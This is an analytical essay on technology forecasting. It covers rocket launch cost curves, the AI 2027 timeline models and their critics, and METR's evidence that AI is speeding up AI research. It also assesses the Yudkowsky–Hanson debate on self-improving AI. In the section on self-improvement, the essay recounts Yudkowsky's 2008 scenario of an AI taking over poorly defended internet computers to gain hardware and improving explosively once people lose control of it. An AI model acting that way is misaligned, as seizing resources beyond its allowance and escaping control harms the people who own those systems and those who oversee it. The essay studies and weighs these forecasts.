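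Rockets are a recent real example. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on 4,405 launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit had fallen from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. Wright's form explains 79% of the variation in cost and Moore's explains 74%. Since 2000 the figures are 95% and 91%. Wright's form fits slightly better, but the gap is probably too small to justify basing a space programme on it.

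The long pause in the middle of the record is more informative. After the Apollo programme ended, costs rose slightly and then stayed roughly level until the early 1990s. This counts against Moore's form, which predicts that costs fall steadily over time. It's also awkward for Wright's, which predicts that costs fall as cumulative output grows, because rockets kept carrying payloads during those years.

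A forecaster who uses Wright's form still has to choose which years to fit. Each doubling of cumulative payload cut the cost by about 17% during the Cold War and by about 44% afterwards. Three more doublings would bring the 2025 cost down to about $2,200 at the Cold War rate, or to about $680 at the later rate.

### The AI 2027 timelines

Forecasters of AI have a much shorter record. Many of them use a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds with a given probability, such as 80%. This length is the AI's time horizon. According to METR's 2025 report, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in the most recent stretch.

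In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder.

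Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who supplied the main estimates, started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. One version of the curve kept the doubling time constant. Another, to which they gave a probability of about 45%, made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into

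4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year of new measurements the curves would still be hard to tell apart. Two years later, one gives tasks of a week or two and the other gives tasks that would take up a good part of a career. The shrinking doubling time also makes other disagreements almost irrelevant. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland said 10 years, which is 80 times as long. With a constant doubling time, that difference delays the arrival by 28 months. With the shrinking one, the delay is less than 8 months. (The full model added a further acceleration, from AI helping with AI research, to every version of the curve.)

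In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal mainly objected that METR's data barely constrained the model's curve. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months.

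titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why it fitted the data that mattered, and endorsed none of them.

| Story about AI time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
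| Growth has been speeding up gently all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at about 10 hours | never | never |

The critique also found that the date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting time horizon. Even a starting horizon of one nanosecond gives an infinite time horizon on the same date. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI assistance had made research in 2022 slower than it would have been without AI.

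In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and his co-authors agreed that people can draw many lines through the data and reach different conclusions. They traced the odd result for 2022 to a bug. In response to the nanosecond example, they argued that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as AIs become more capable. That is a fair answer, but it makes the forecast depend on a relation between capability and doubling time that the data didn't establish.

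They defended the accelerating curve mainly on conceptual grounds. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because METR measures length by how long people take. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing and research, the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point, since an exponential curve never reaches infinity. They added that long tasks mostly call for the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

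The argument from infinity is valid if its premises hold, but it does not establish when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. The authors consider this conceivable but unlikely. Lifland's own intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin with tasks of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, the results suggested that the model's curve accelerated too early. The measurements available in 2025 covered much shorter tasks, for which even he expected little acceleration.

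Small changes to the curve shift the forecast a great deal. For their next model the authors changed the reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%. With the 2025 starting values, that change alone would move the infinite point from 45 months to 56. The authors also corrected errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few they had found themselves. These corrections moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called such revisions normal and paid each critic $500. They also argued that the alternative to a flawed model is "vibes", which is true, though readers usually give a curve fitted to data more weight than a guess.

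In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Meanwhile, progress on measurable quantities was slower than the scenario had supposed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

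By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate. The group added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

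In a simple version of the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, reaching full automation in May 2028. The update also cites a lower bound of 1.04 for the present speed-up, which would put the date in spring 2030. A calculation that starts from a survey of Anthropic's staff, using a fourfold speed-up and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, gives late spring 2027. The required speed-up is easier to estimate than the required time horizon, but the present speed-up is very uncertain.

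All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods extend the same few years of progress. The three forecasters' overall medians for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The fastest of titotal's six stories, which put superhuman coding in mid-2026, had therefore failed by then.

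On 10 November 2026, the group moved its forecast dates earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

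Others dispute the measurements. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too long for both companies. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which implies that time horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the forecasts assume. A constant gap might only have meant a delay, of about two years for a factor of 33 at 4.5 months per doubling.

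### Breaking a tie

More data of the same kind won't separate two explanations that both predict it. In the example of the 20% cost reduction, Moore's and Wright's forms make the same predictions as long as cumulative production grows at 0.30 a year. Suppose that growth then drops at once to 0.10, that cost figures have a typical error of 10%, and that the cost follows Wright's form exactly. A single observation made one year after the change would favour Wright's form by only 1.2 to 1, while one made after five years would favour it by about 180 to 1.

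Analysts should therefore look for industries in which production was erratic. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains why suitable cases are hard to find. Cumulative production follows a steady curve even when annual production doesn't, because adding up output smooths the fluctuations. If the industry in the example made only half as many units as expected in one year, Wright's form would predict a 5% fall in cost that year instead of 9%. A change in the price of steel could easily hide the difference.

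A slump in output could also test a third explanation, which Nagy and colleagues credit to Goddard. It holds that cost depends on annual production, because large factories make each unit more cheaply. If output fell for several years, costs would rise under Goddard's explanation but keep falling slowly under Wright's form. Output rarely fell sharply in the 62 technologies, so they couldn't provide a good test.

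Where history offers no such case, an analyst can study the causes directly. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) recommends this, alongside comparing how well rival formulas predict. Terzi and Nicoli did it for rockets by separating two ways the average cost can fall. Operators can learn to fly the same family of rockets more cheaply, or customers can move their payloads to a cheaper family. Before 1995 the whole decline came from customers moving, and costs within families rose. Since then both have contributed, but customers moving to cheaper rockets has contributed more.

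Across all rockets, costs fell by 21% with each doubling of cumulative payload, but within a family of rockets they fell by only about 6%. Three more doublings would cut costs by about half at the overall rate and by 17% at the rate within a family. A forecast of $1,900 a kilogram therefore depends partly on somebody introducing another much cheaper rocket, which may not happen just because the present ones fly more often.

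The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is also about what caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments probably caused part of it. He adds that faster AI research at one company is no evidence about the later step from automated AI research to superintelligence, which may need data from other fields. If Anthropic's models caused the acceleration, better models should increase it, but if the company just ran more experiments, the acceleration will last only as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

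Until somebody settles such a question, forecasters can publish a separate forecast for each explanation. This is more useful than choosing the curve that fits slightly better, because it shows readers which fact to watch. Lifland and colleagues did something similar in November when they kept only the simulated histories in their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7. Among those histories, the median date for an AI able to replace human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because fewer of the steepest curves passed through both points.

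## Self-improving AI: the forecast of 2008 and its record

The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 looks like a weak and early form of what Yudkowsky forecast in 2008. He thought an AI would eventually start to improve itself and then, within weeks or even hours, become far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. Enough has happened since then to check much of what each wrote.

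### How feedback changes growth

The idea was older than their debate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". To explain why feedback matters so much, Yudkowsky used the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the payments has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with the payments gets a larger payment every year. In the first case the total depends only on time,

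y = f(t),

and in the second its rate of growth depends on how large it already is,

dy/dt = f(y).

If the rate m is constant, the first total is mt, a straight line. The second equation becomes dy/dt = my, and its solution, y = e^(mt), grows like compound interest.

An AI could create the same kind of loop. Writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories is usually an ordinary programming problem, but an AI that uses the old method itself can install the new one and start on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky thought people who said humanity was already improving itself had missed this difference, since neither farming nor science changed how human neurons work.

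Interest grows in strict proportion to the money invested, and nothing guarantees that an AI's progress would grow in proportion to its ability. A slightly more general equation shows how much depends on this:

dy/dt = y^r.

Here y is the AI's ability, starting from 1, and r describes the returns to ability. If ability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^r. The solution is y = e^t when r is 1, and otherwise

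y = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)).

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When r is above 1, ability reaches infinity at time 1/(r − 1). No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must slow the growth before then. At time 1, the fastest curve is only 23% above the slowest, so a forecaster whose measurements were off by 10% would struggle to tell which curve an AI was following. The accelerating curves for time horizons had the same problem.

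Yudkowsky warned against taking such equations literally. He doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving them, and used them mainly to argue that the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked.

### Stall or explode

Even so, he concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, and he gave examples of both. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code may make it 50% faster, but a second run gains nothing. EURISKO, an AI program of the early 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those it used to make revisions. It improved for a while and then stalled.

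His example of an explosion was a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If every neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006 more, the reaction grows. We can apply the same reasoning to improvements. If each improvement makes k further improvements possible, the first one leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

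That is 10 improvements when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, there is no limit.

The chain reaction supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than the feedback equation does. When r is 0.8, the percentage growth rate falls, but growth never stops, and ability reaches 243 at time 10. The equation also doesn't specify a unit of time. If one unit is ten years and r is 1.2, the AI takes ten years to triple its ability and thirty to multiply it by a hundred, so people would have decades of warning before the explosion in year 50. If one unit is a month and r is 0.8, the AI becomes about 450 times as capable within a year. Anyone living through that would call it an explosion, although growth in the equation is explosive only when r is above 1.

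Yudkowsky had separate reasons to expect a short unit of time. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. An AI might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet and get thousands of times more hardware in minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. He imagined an AI whose planned improvements would take fifty years. Even if ten thousand times more computing power made it only ten times faster, it would finish them in five years.

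He also argued from history. Under natural selection of roughly constant strength, brains had improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains had then stayed roughly the same while knowledge grew about exponentially. If the products of this process began to redesign the brains, he thought, only a very particular law of diminishing returns would keep progress at a speed that people could follow. He called this a narrow "keyhole". He conceded that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where natural selection had not.

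Hanson criticized this argument by comparing it to over-optimistic business plans, whose forecasts investors call "hockey sticks" because the line on the graph is flat at first and then turns sharply upwards. Someone who writes down many possible growth equations may find that nearly all of them stall or explode, but that result depends on which equations they chose. Adding more explosive equations to the list wouldn't make an explosion any more likely.

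He also denied that feedback was new. A larger population includes more inventors, whose inventions can support a larger population. Cheaper transport lets firms sell over a wider area and specialise more, and some then specialise in improving transport. Growth theory includes many loops like these, yet few nations or species ever grow a thousandfold. Hanson cited the fact that we have detected no other civilisations in the universe as further evidence that explosive growth is rare. His growth modes led him to expect another sudden jump, which he thought would be worldwide.

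Yudkowsky replied that some hockey-stick growth forecasts come true, as Microsoft's and Google's had. He thought many diminishing returns in human economies came from taxes, regulation and badly run organisations, which a single mind wouldn't face. Hanson answered that people everywhere pick the easiest improvements first. He didn't deny that growth can explode, but he thought that finding models in which it does was little evidence about whether it will.

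When Hanson asked for a precise definition of recursion, Yudkowsky said it required a new link from the end of a chain of optimisers back to the design of one near the start, as when minds begin to make minds. Hanson thought his transport example also had a new loop. On Yudkowsky's definition it doesn't really qualify, because better roads don't redesign the engineers' brains. But the newness of a loop is no reason to think that r is above 1 or that the unit of time is short, so Hanson's objection stands. His own evidence has a similar gap, because it comes from firms, nations and species, none of which could redesign the minds doing the work.

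### What the two sides got right and wrong

Both men also made claims that events could contradict more directly. The table gives the state of the main ones in December 2026.

| Claim in 2008 | Made by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations will probably arrive before other machine intelligence | Hanson | Refuted, or very nearly |
| AIs of different designs will share little of what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Mostly refuted |
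| Programmers are unlikely to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability | Yudkowsky | Refuted for much mental work |
| AI will not consist of many specialists that match people only as a group | Yudkowsky | Supported |
| No single AI will go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful | Hanson | Holds so far |
| AI progress will speed up when AI does the research | Yudkowsky | Supported, but the size is disputed |
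| An AI in full control of its own improvement will stall or explode | Yudkowsky | Untested |

A brain emulation is a copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to think when it runs on a computer. Hanson expected emulations in two to six decades, between 2028 and 2068. He accepted older AI researchers' opinion that programming an AI directly would take many decades, so he guessed that emulation would come first. The dates haven't passed, but his guess about the order looks wrong. In 2024 neuroscientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working copy. Meanwhile, general-purpose AI models write software, answer questions in almost any field and help to develop their successors. Hanson could reply that full machine intelligence hasn't arrived yet, but emulation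 would have to advance very quickly to come first.

Yudkowsky was right that emulation wouldn't come first, but neither he nor Hanson described the method that did. Hanson's summary of their common ground listed emulation and direct coding, which would rely on a few big insights and many small ones. Engineers instead used fairly simple programs to train very large neural networks on huge amounts of text. Hanson had also compared minds to cities, which work well mostly because people get many details right. That was a sensible reason to doubt that a single brilliant theory would produce a superior mind, and no such theory has appeared. But the networks acquired most of the details through training, so engineers didn't have to work them out one by one.

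Yudkowsky expected that other AIs would not be able to use one AI's improvements, and this was central to his case that a single AI would pull ahead. In 2008 a programmer could get a ready-made database of chess games, but not what another program had learned from them. Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs running the same code would have trouble exchanging thoughts. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and build on that concept in its own internal language.

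Developers now routinely download a trained network and adapt it with a little more training, keeping most of what it learned about language and the world. GPT-OSS-20B, which Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes, is one of many models available in this way. Yudkowsky had allowed an exception for AIs built on the same design, and this became the normal case when most of the field settled on the transformer. Part of his claim survives, since developers generally can't copy knowledge directly between networks of different designs, though they can train one network on text written by another. The main barrier to sharing knowledge is now secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared in November 2026 with most of its key evidence removed, because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

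The record supports Yudkowsky's view of specialised AI. He thought any AI that could do biology research as people do would also be able to learn many other jobs. Today's leading models are general in this sense, since the same model can draft a contract and debug a program.

His forecast of how AI would reach human ability was less accurate. For much mental work, programmers pushed AI fairly smoothly up to average human level by 2025, which he had thought unlikely. He had ruled out a longer version of this path, in which programmers push AI somewhat past the level of a very smart person and it keeps improving smoothly. AI companies appear to be partway along this path, so the next few years should test that part of his forecast.

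No AI has suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, and the public has watched several companies' models improve over many years. This is only weak evidence for Hanson's view over Yudkowsky's. Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise at 1% at most, and attributed an estimate of 10% to Yudkowsky. Even if we learned that it would never happen, that would favour 1% over 10% by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

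### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far on whether the feedback loop has started. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Their main finding was that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this.

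The estimate of a doubling is rough. According to Lorica, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes a single jump hard to believe.

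Most of the evidence comes from well-specified tasks that a program can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The size of the effect surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But in the spring METR (2026) had already objected that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed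 the company's early warning threshold.

If AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better software. Suppose computing power supplied a third of the old pace and software two thirds. If computing power's contribution stays the same, doubling the total requires software to supply five thirds of the old pace, or 2.5 times as much as before. If each had supplied half, software would have to supply three times as much as before.

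Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives the two equal weight, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's with slightly different weights,

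software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

Tadepalli also argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, Greenblatt's weights | Labour needed if computing for experiments grows as much |
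|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

Cotra settles on a speed-up of about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster and AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She describes this as every researcher getting ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support for her estimate. METR had found in the spring that surveys of this kind are not very informative, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

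After counting the growth in computing for experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. A rough calculation also gives less than half. If labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in software progress, measured in doublings, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. This is consistent with METR's statement about computing power, which concerned training, not experiments. However, if the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from computing, which makes its share harder to define.

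The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to any of this. METR's Thomas Kwa considers a case in which researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each unit of progress needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double useful output. Under these assumptions, if a company's code output rises far more than that, either the other work has sped up too or much of the extra code contributes little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

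We can now connect the evidence with the feedback equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. Suppose that AI multiplies researchers' labour by A^a, and that each further percentage gain comes more slowly by a factor of A^b as the easy ideas run out. With equal weights and a fixed amount of computing for experiments,

dA/dt = A × A^(a/2) × A^(−b) = A^(1 + a/2 − b).

If a is 1 and b is 0.3, the exponent is 1.2 and growth explodes. If b is 0.7, the exponent is 0.8 and growth keeps slowing in percentage terms. The outcome depends on whether AI's help with research increases faster than ideas get harder to find. A single figure for how much the pace rose in one year isn't enough to determine this, particularly if Anthropic was also adding computing power for experiments.

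Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration in that time. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust.

The feedback equation describes an AI only if four scope conditions hold, and in late 2026 they held to different degrees:

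- **The AI does the research.** This was partly true. METR wrote that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".
- **The results improve the AI that does the next round.** This was broadly true, since Claude helps Anthropic develop later versions of Claude. The loop runs through a company that trains a new model, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a program rewriting its own code.
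- **No other input holds the research back.** METR saw nothing that would, but Tadepalli's argument suggests that the pace depends heavily on computing power for experiments.
- **Ideas don't get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.** Nobody has shown whether this is true.

Of Yudkowsky's two main claims, the forecast that progress would speed up when AI took over research has good support, although AI has taken over only part of that research. The other, stall-or-explode, does not yet have such support. A doubling of the pace over a year is fast, but outside researchers had time to study it for 11 weeks and publish their results. That puts it within the range of speeds he thought an AI would almost certainly miss. He could fairly answer that people still do part of the work and that his argument applies once they don't.

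### The 2021 dispute over the miss

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the 2008 forecast in September 2021, nobody had such measurements. AI had become far more capable over the previous decade without improving itself in any important way. Ngo cited what he considered strong arguments by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would make substantial progress before self-improvement took over.

Yudkowsky said he had changed his view because of events rather than Christiano's arguments. He cited AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rise of deep learning. He said that when he was arguing with Hanson, few people thought of running a program on 10,000 specialised chips and getting real progress. He saw this as a way to reach powerful AI without self-improvement, and concluded that his own argument had been correct but about the wrong subject.

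Ngo objected that this looked more like an early success than an early failure. Yudkowsky answered that it was Hanson's case for slow progress that had failed early. He blamed himself for focusing on the most interesting reason Hanson might be wrong, while the audience agreed with Hanson, and overlooking a duller one.

This defence has some merit. If an engineer correctly calculates that a bridge will collapse under a 50-tonne lorry, but a flood washes the bridge away first, the calculation is still correct and will be useful for the next bridge. Forecasters who discard a sound causal model whenever another cause acts first will soon have no models left. The events of 2026 also support Yudkowsky, because progress sped up, as his model implied, once AI began to do a substantial part of AI research.

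But the 2008 posts don't fully support his defence. In 2021 he said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an already advanced AI to go much further, never as the way AI would reach human-level generality. Yet the first path on his 2008 list starts with an AI less intelligent than its programmers, which improves itself to the level of a very smart person and then beyond. He called this the main nightmare scenario for how a dangerous AI might arise. He allowed that programmers might do the work instead, but thought this less likely.

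The old posts also covered the subject he later said he had missed. He wrote that computer hardware was far ahead of AI theory, and that a badly designed program would gain little from even vastly more computing power. He wouldn't have feared Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, even on a machine the size of the Moon. He was probably right about Cyc, but his belief that progress required new insights made it easy to overlook how much simple methods could achieve on larger computers. That was a mistake about how AI works, which goes beyond choosing the wrong topic.

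Ngo's point about the unstated premise is therefore the stronger one for judging whether the forecast was good. If a flood destroys a bridge, that refutes an engineer who predicted that a lorry would destroy it, but not one who said only that it would collapse if a lorry crossed it. Yudkowsky made both kinds of statement in 2008, and his conditional statements have held up much better than his expectations about which path AI would take.

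Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to learn from the surprise. Ngo argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that an unspecified revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement would matter. He argued that the chance of another revolution should likewise have made Yudkowsky less confident in 2021 in his argument that advanced AI would lead to extinction, because it also assumed that nothing would intervene. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution was possible but saw no reason to expect it to undermine that particular argument. He compared counting on a revolution with particular benefits to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37.

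This bears on their argument about whether the messiness of the real world shifts results in a predictable direction. Suppose that a forecaster's argument gives an outcome a 90% chance if its scope conditions hold, and that without the argument the forecaster would say 20%. If the conditions are 80% likely to hold, the overall chance is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

If the conditions are only 50% likely to hold, the forecast is 55%. So Ngo was right that messiness affects confidence predictably, because it moves the forecast away from the argument and towards what the forecaster would have believed without it. Yudkowsky was also right that messiness alone doesn't show what will happen instead. If the forecaster's other evidence had supported 95%, the same doubt about the conditions would have raised the forecast.

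Messiness in the sense of friction, such as late deliveries or slow experiments, usually delays things, which is why students finish their theses late. Surprises about which method will work can either speed progress up or slow it down. In AI, they brought powerful systems much sooner than Hanson expected, and by a route that Yudkowsky hadn't considered. A forecaster in 2008 who added a few decades for real-world complications would have made the forecast less accurate.

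In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky still held his 2008 claim that a sufficiently smart AI would improve itself explosively if people lost control of it, and he pointed out that nothing had refuted this. Nothing had tested it either, and a direct test would be extremely dangerous. AI companies could provide indirect evidence by letting outsiders measure how the pace of research changes as people do less of the work. If each reduction in people's share of the work brings a larger speed-up than the last, with computing power for experiments held constant, his claim will look much stronger, whereas shrinking gains would make Hanson's point about easy improvements look much stronger.

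## Advance predictions and explanations after the fact

In the 2021 discussion, Ngo also doubted how far anyone could rely on expected utility theory, the idea that consistent agents weigh outcomes by their probability. Yudkowsky based much of his pessimism about advanced AI on this theory. They spent most of an hour arguing about what it had successfully predicted and whether that mattered.

### Ngo's argument

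Ngo's reasoning can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

- Deep theories tend to make successful predictions in places where nobody had thought of applying them.
- People easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and testing its predictions is almost the only reliable protection.
- Expected utility theory has produced few successful predictions of this kind about minds.
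- People should therefore limit their confidence in what it implies about advanced AI.

Ngo supported the first premise with the central limit theorem from probability theory, which states that the average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve even if the single measurements don't. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a success, including methods for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy, because a useful algorithm doesn't show that an AI will work the same way inside. He was right, but his answer makes the third premise harder to reject, because it leaves only evidence from actual minds.

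Ngo cared most about the second premise. He pointed out that people smarter than either of them had badly misjudged how well their theories fitted old data. He later explained that he wanted predictions mainly to tell well-defined concepts from suggestive metaphors. For example, fluid dynamics doesn't apply to the economy just because money flows and markets can be turbulent. Expected utility has an exact meaning in a game with listed outcomes and known odds, but Ngo couldn't tell whether it still had one when Yudkowsky applied it to an AI.

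### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes plenty of predictions, but that they look trivial because people already expect them from common sense. He thought evolutionary psychology had the same problem. When it predicts that people will enjoy sex, a sceptic will object that everybody already knew this. Yet if evolution hadn't shaped their desires, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people will want some things more than others, and that they will look for a new way to make money when a regulation blocks the old one. His favourite evidence was the Apollo programme, in which people reached the Moon using brains that natural selection had shaped for life on the savanna.

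He also thought known facts had to count as evidence because there was so little else to go on. He knew of only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and he expected anyone who refused to learn from them to rely on some other theory without admitting it. He compared his position to being lost in a forest and guessing which way is north. He would be less confident than if he had a map, but he saw no point in constantly announcing that he lacked one.

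Having only two examples is a good reason to use both. But the human example is less favourable to the theory than Yudkowsky's illustrations suggest. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way no utility function can explain. In a common version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million the first time and the $5 million gamble the second time. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

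U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1), so 0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5),

and the second implies the opposite.

Yudkowsky could reply that he expected AIs to follow the theory only roughly, and people do nearly always prefer a larger prize to a smaller one at the same odds. But a looser claim is harder to distinguish from other theories in which agents have goals.

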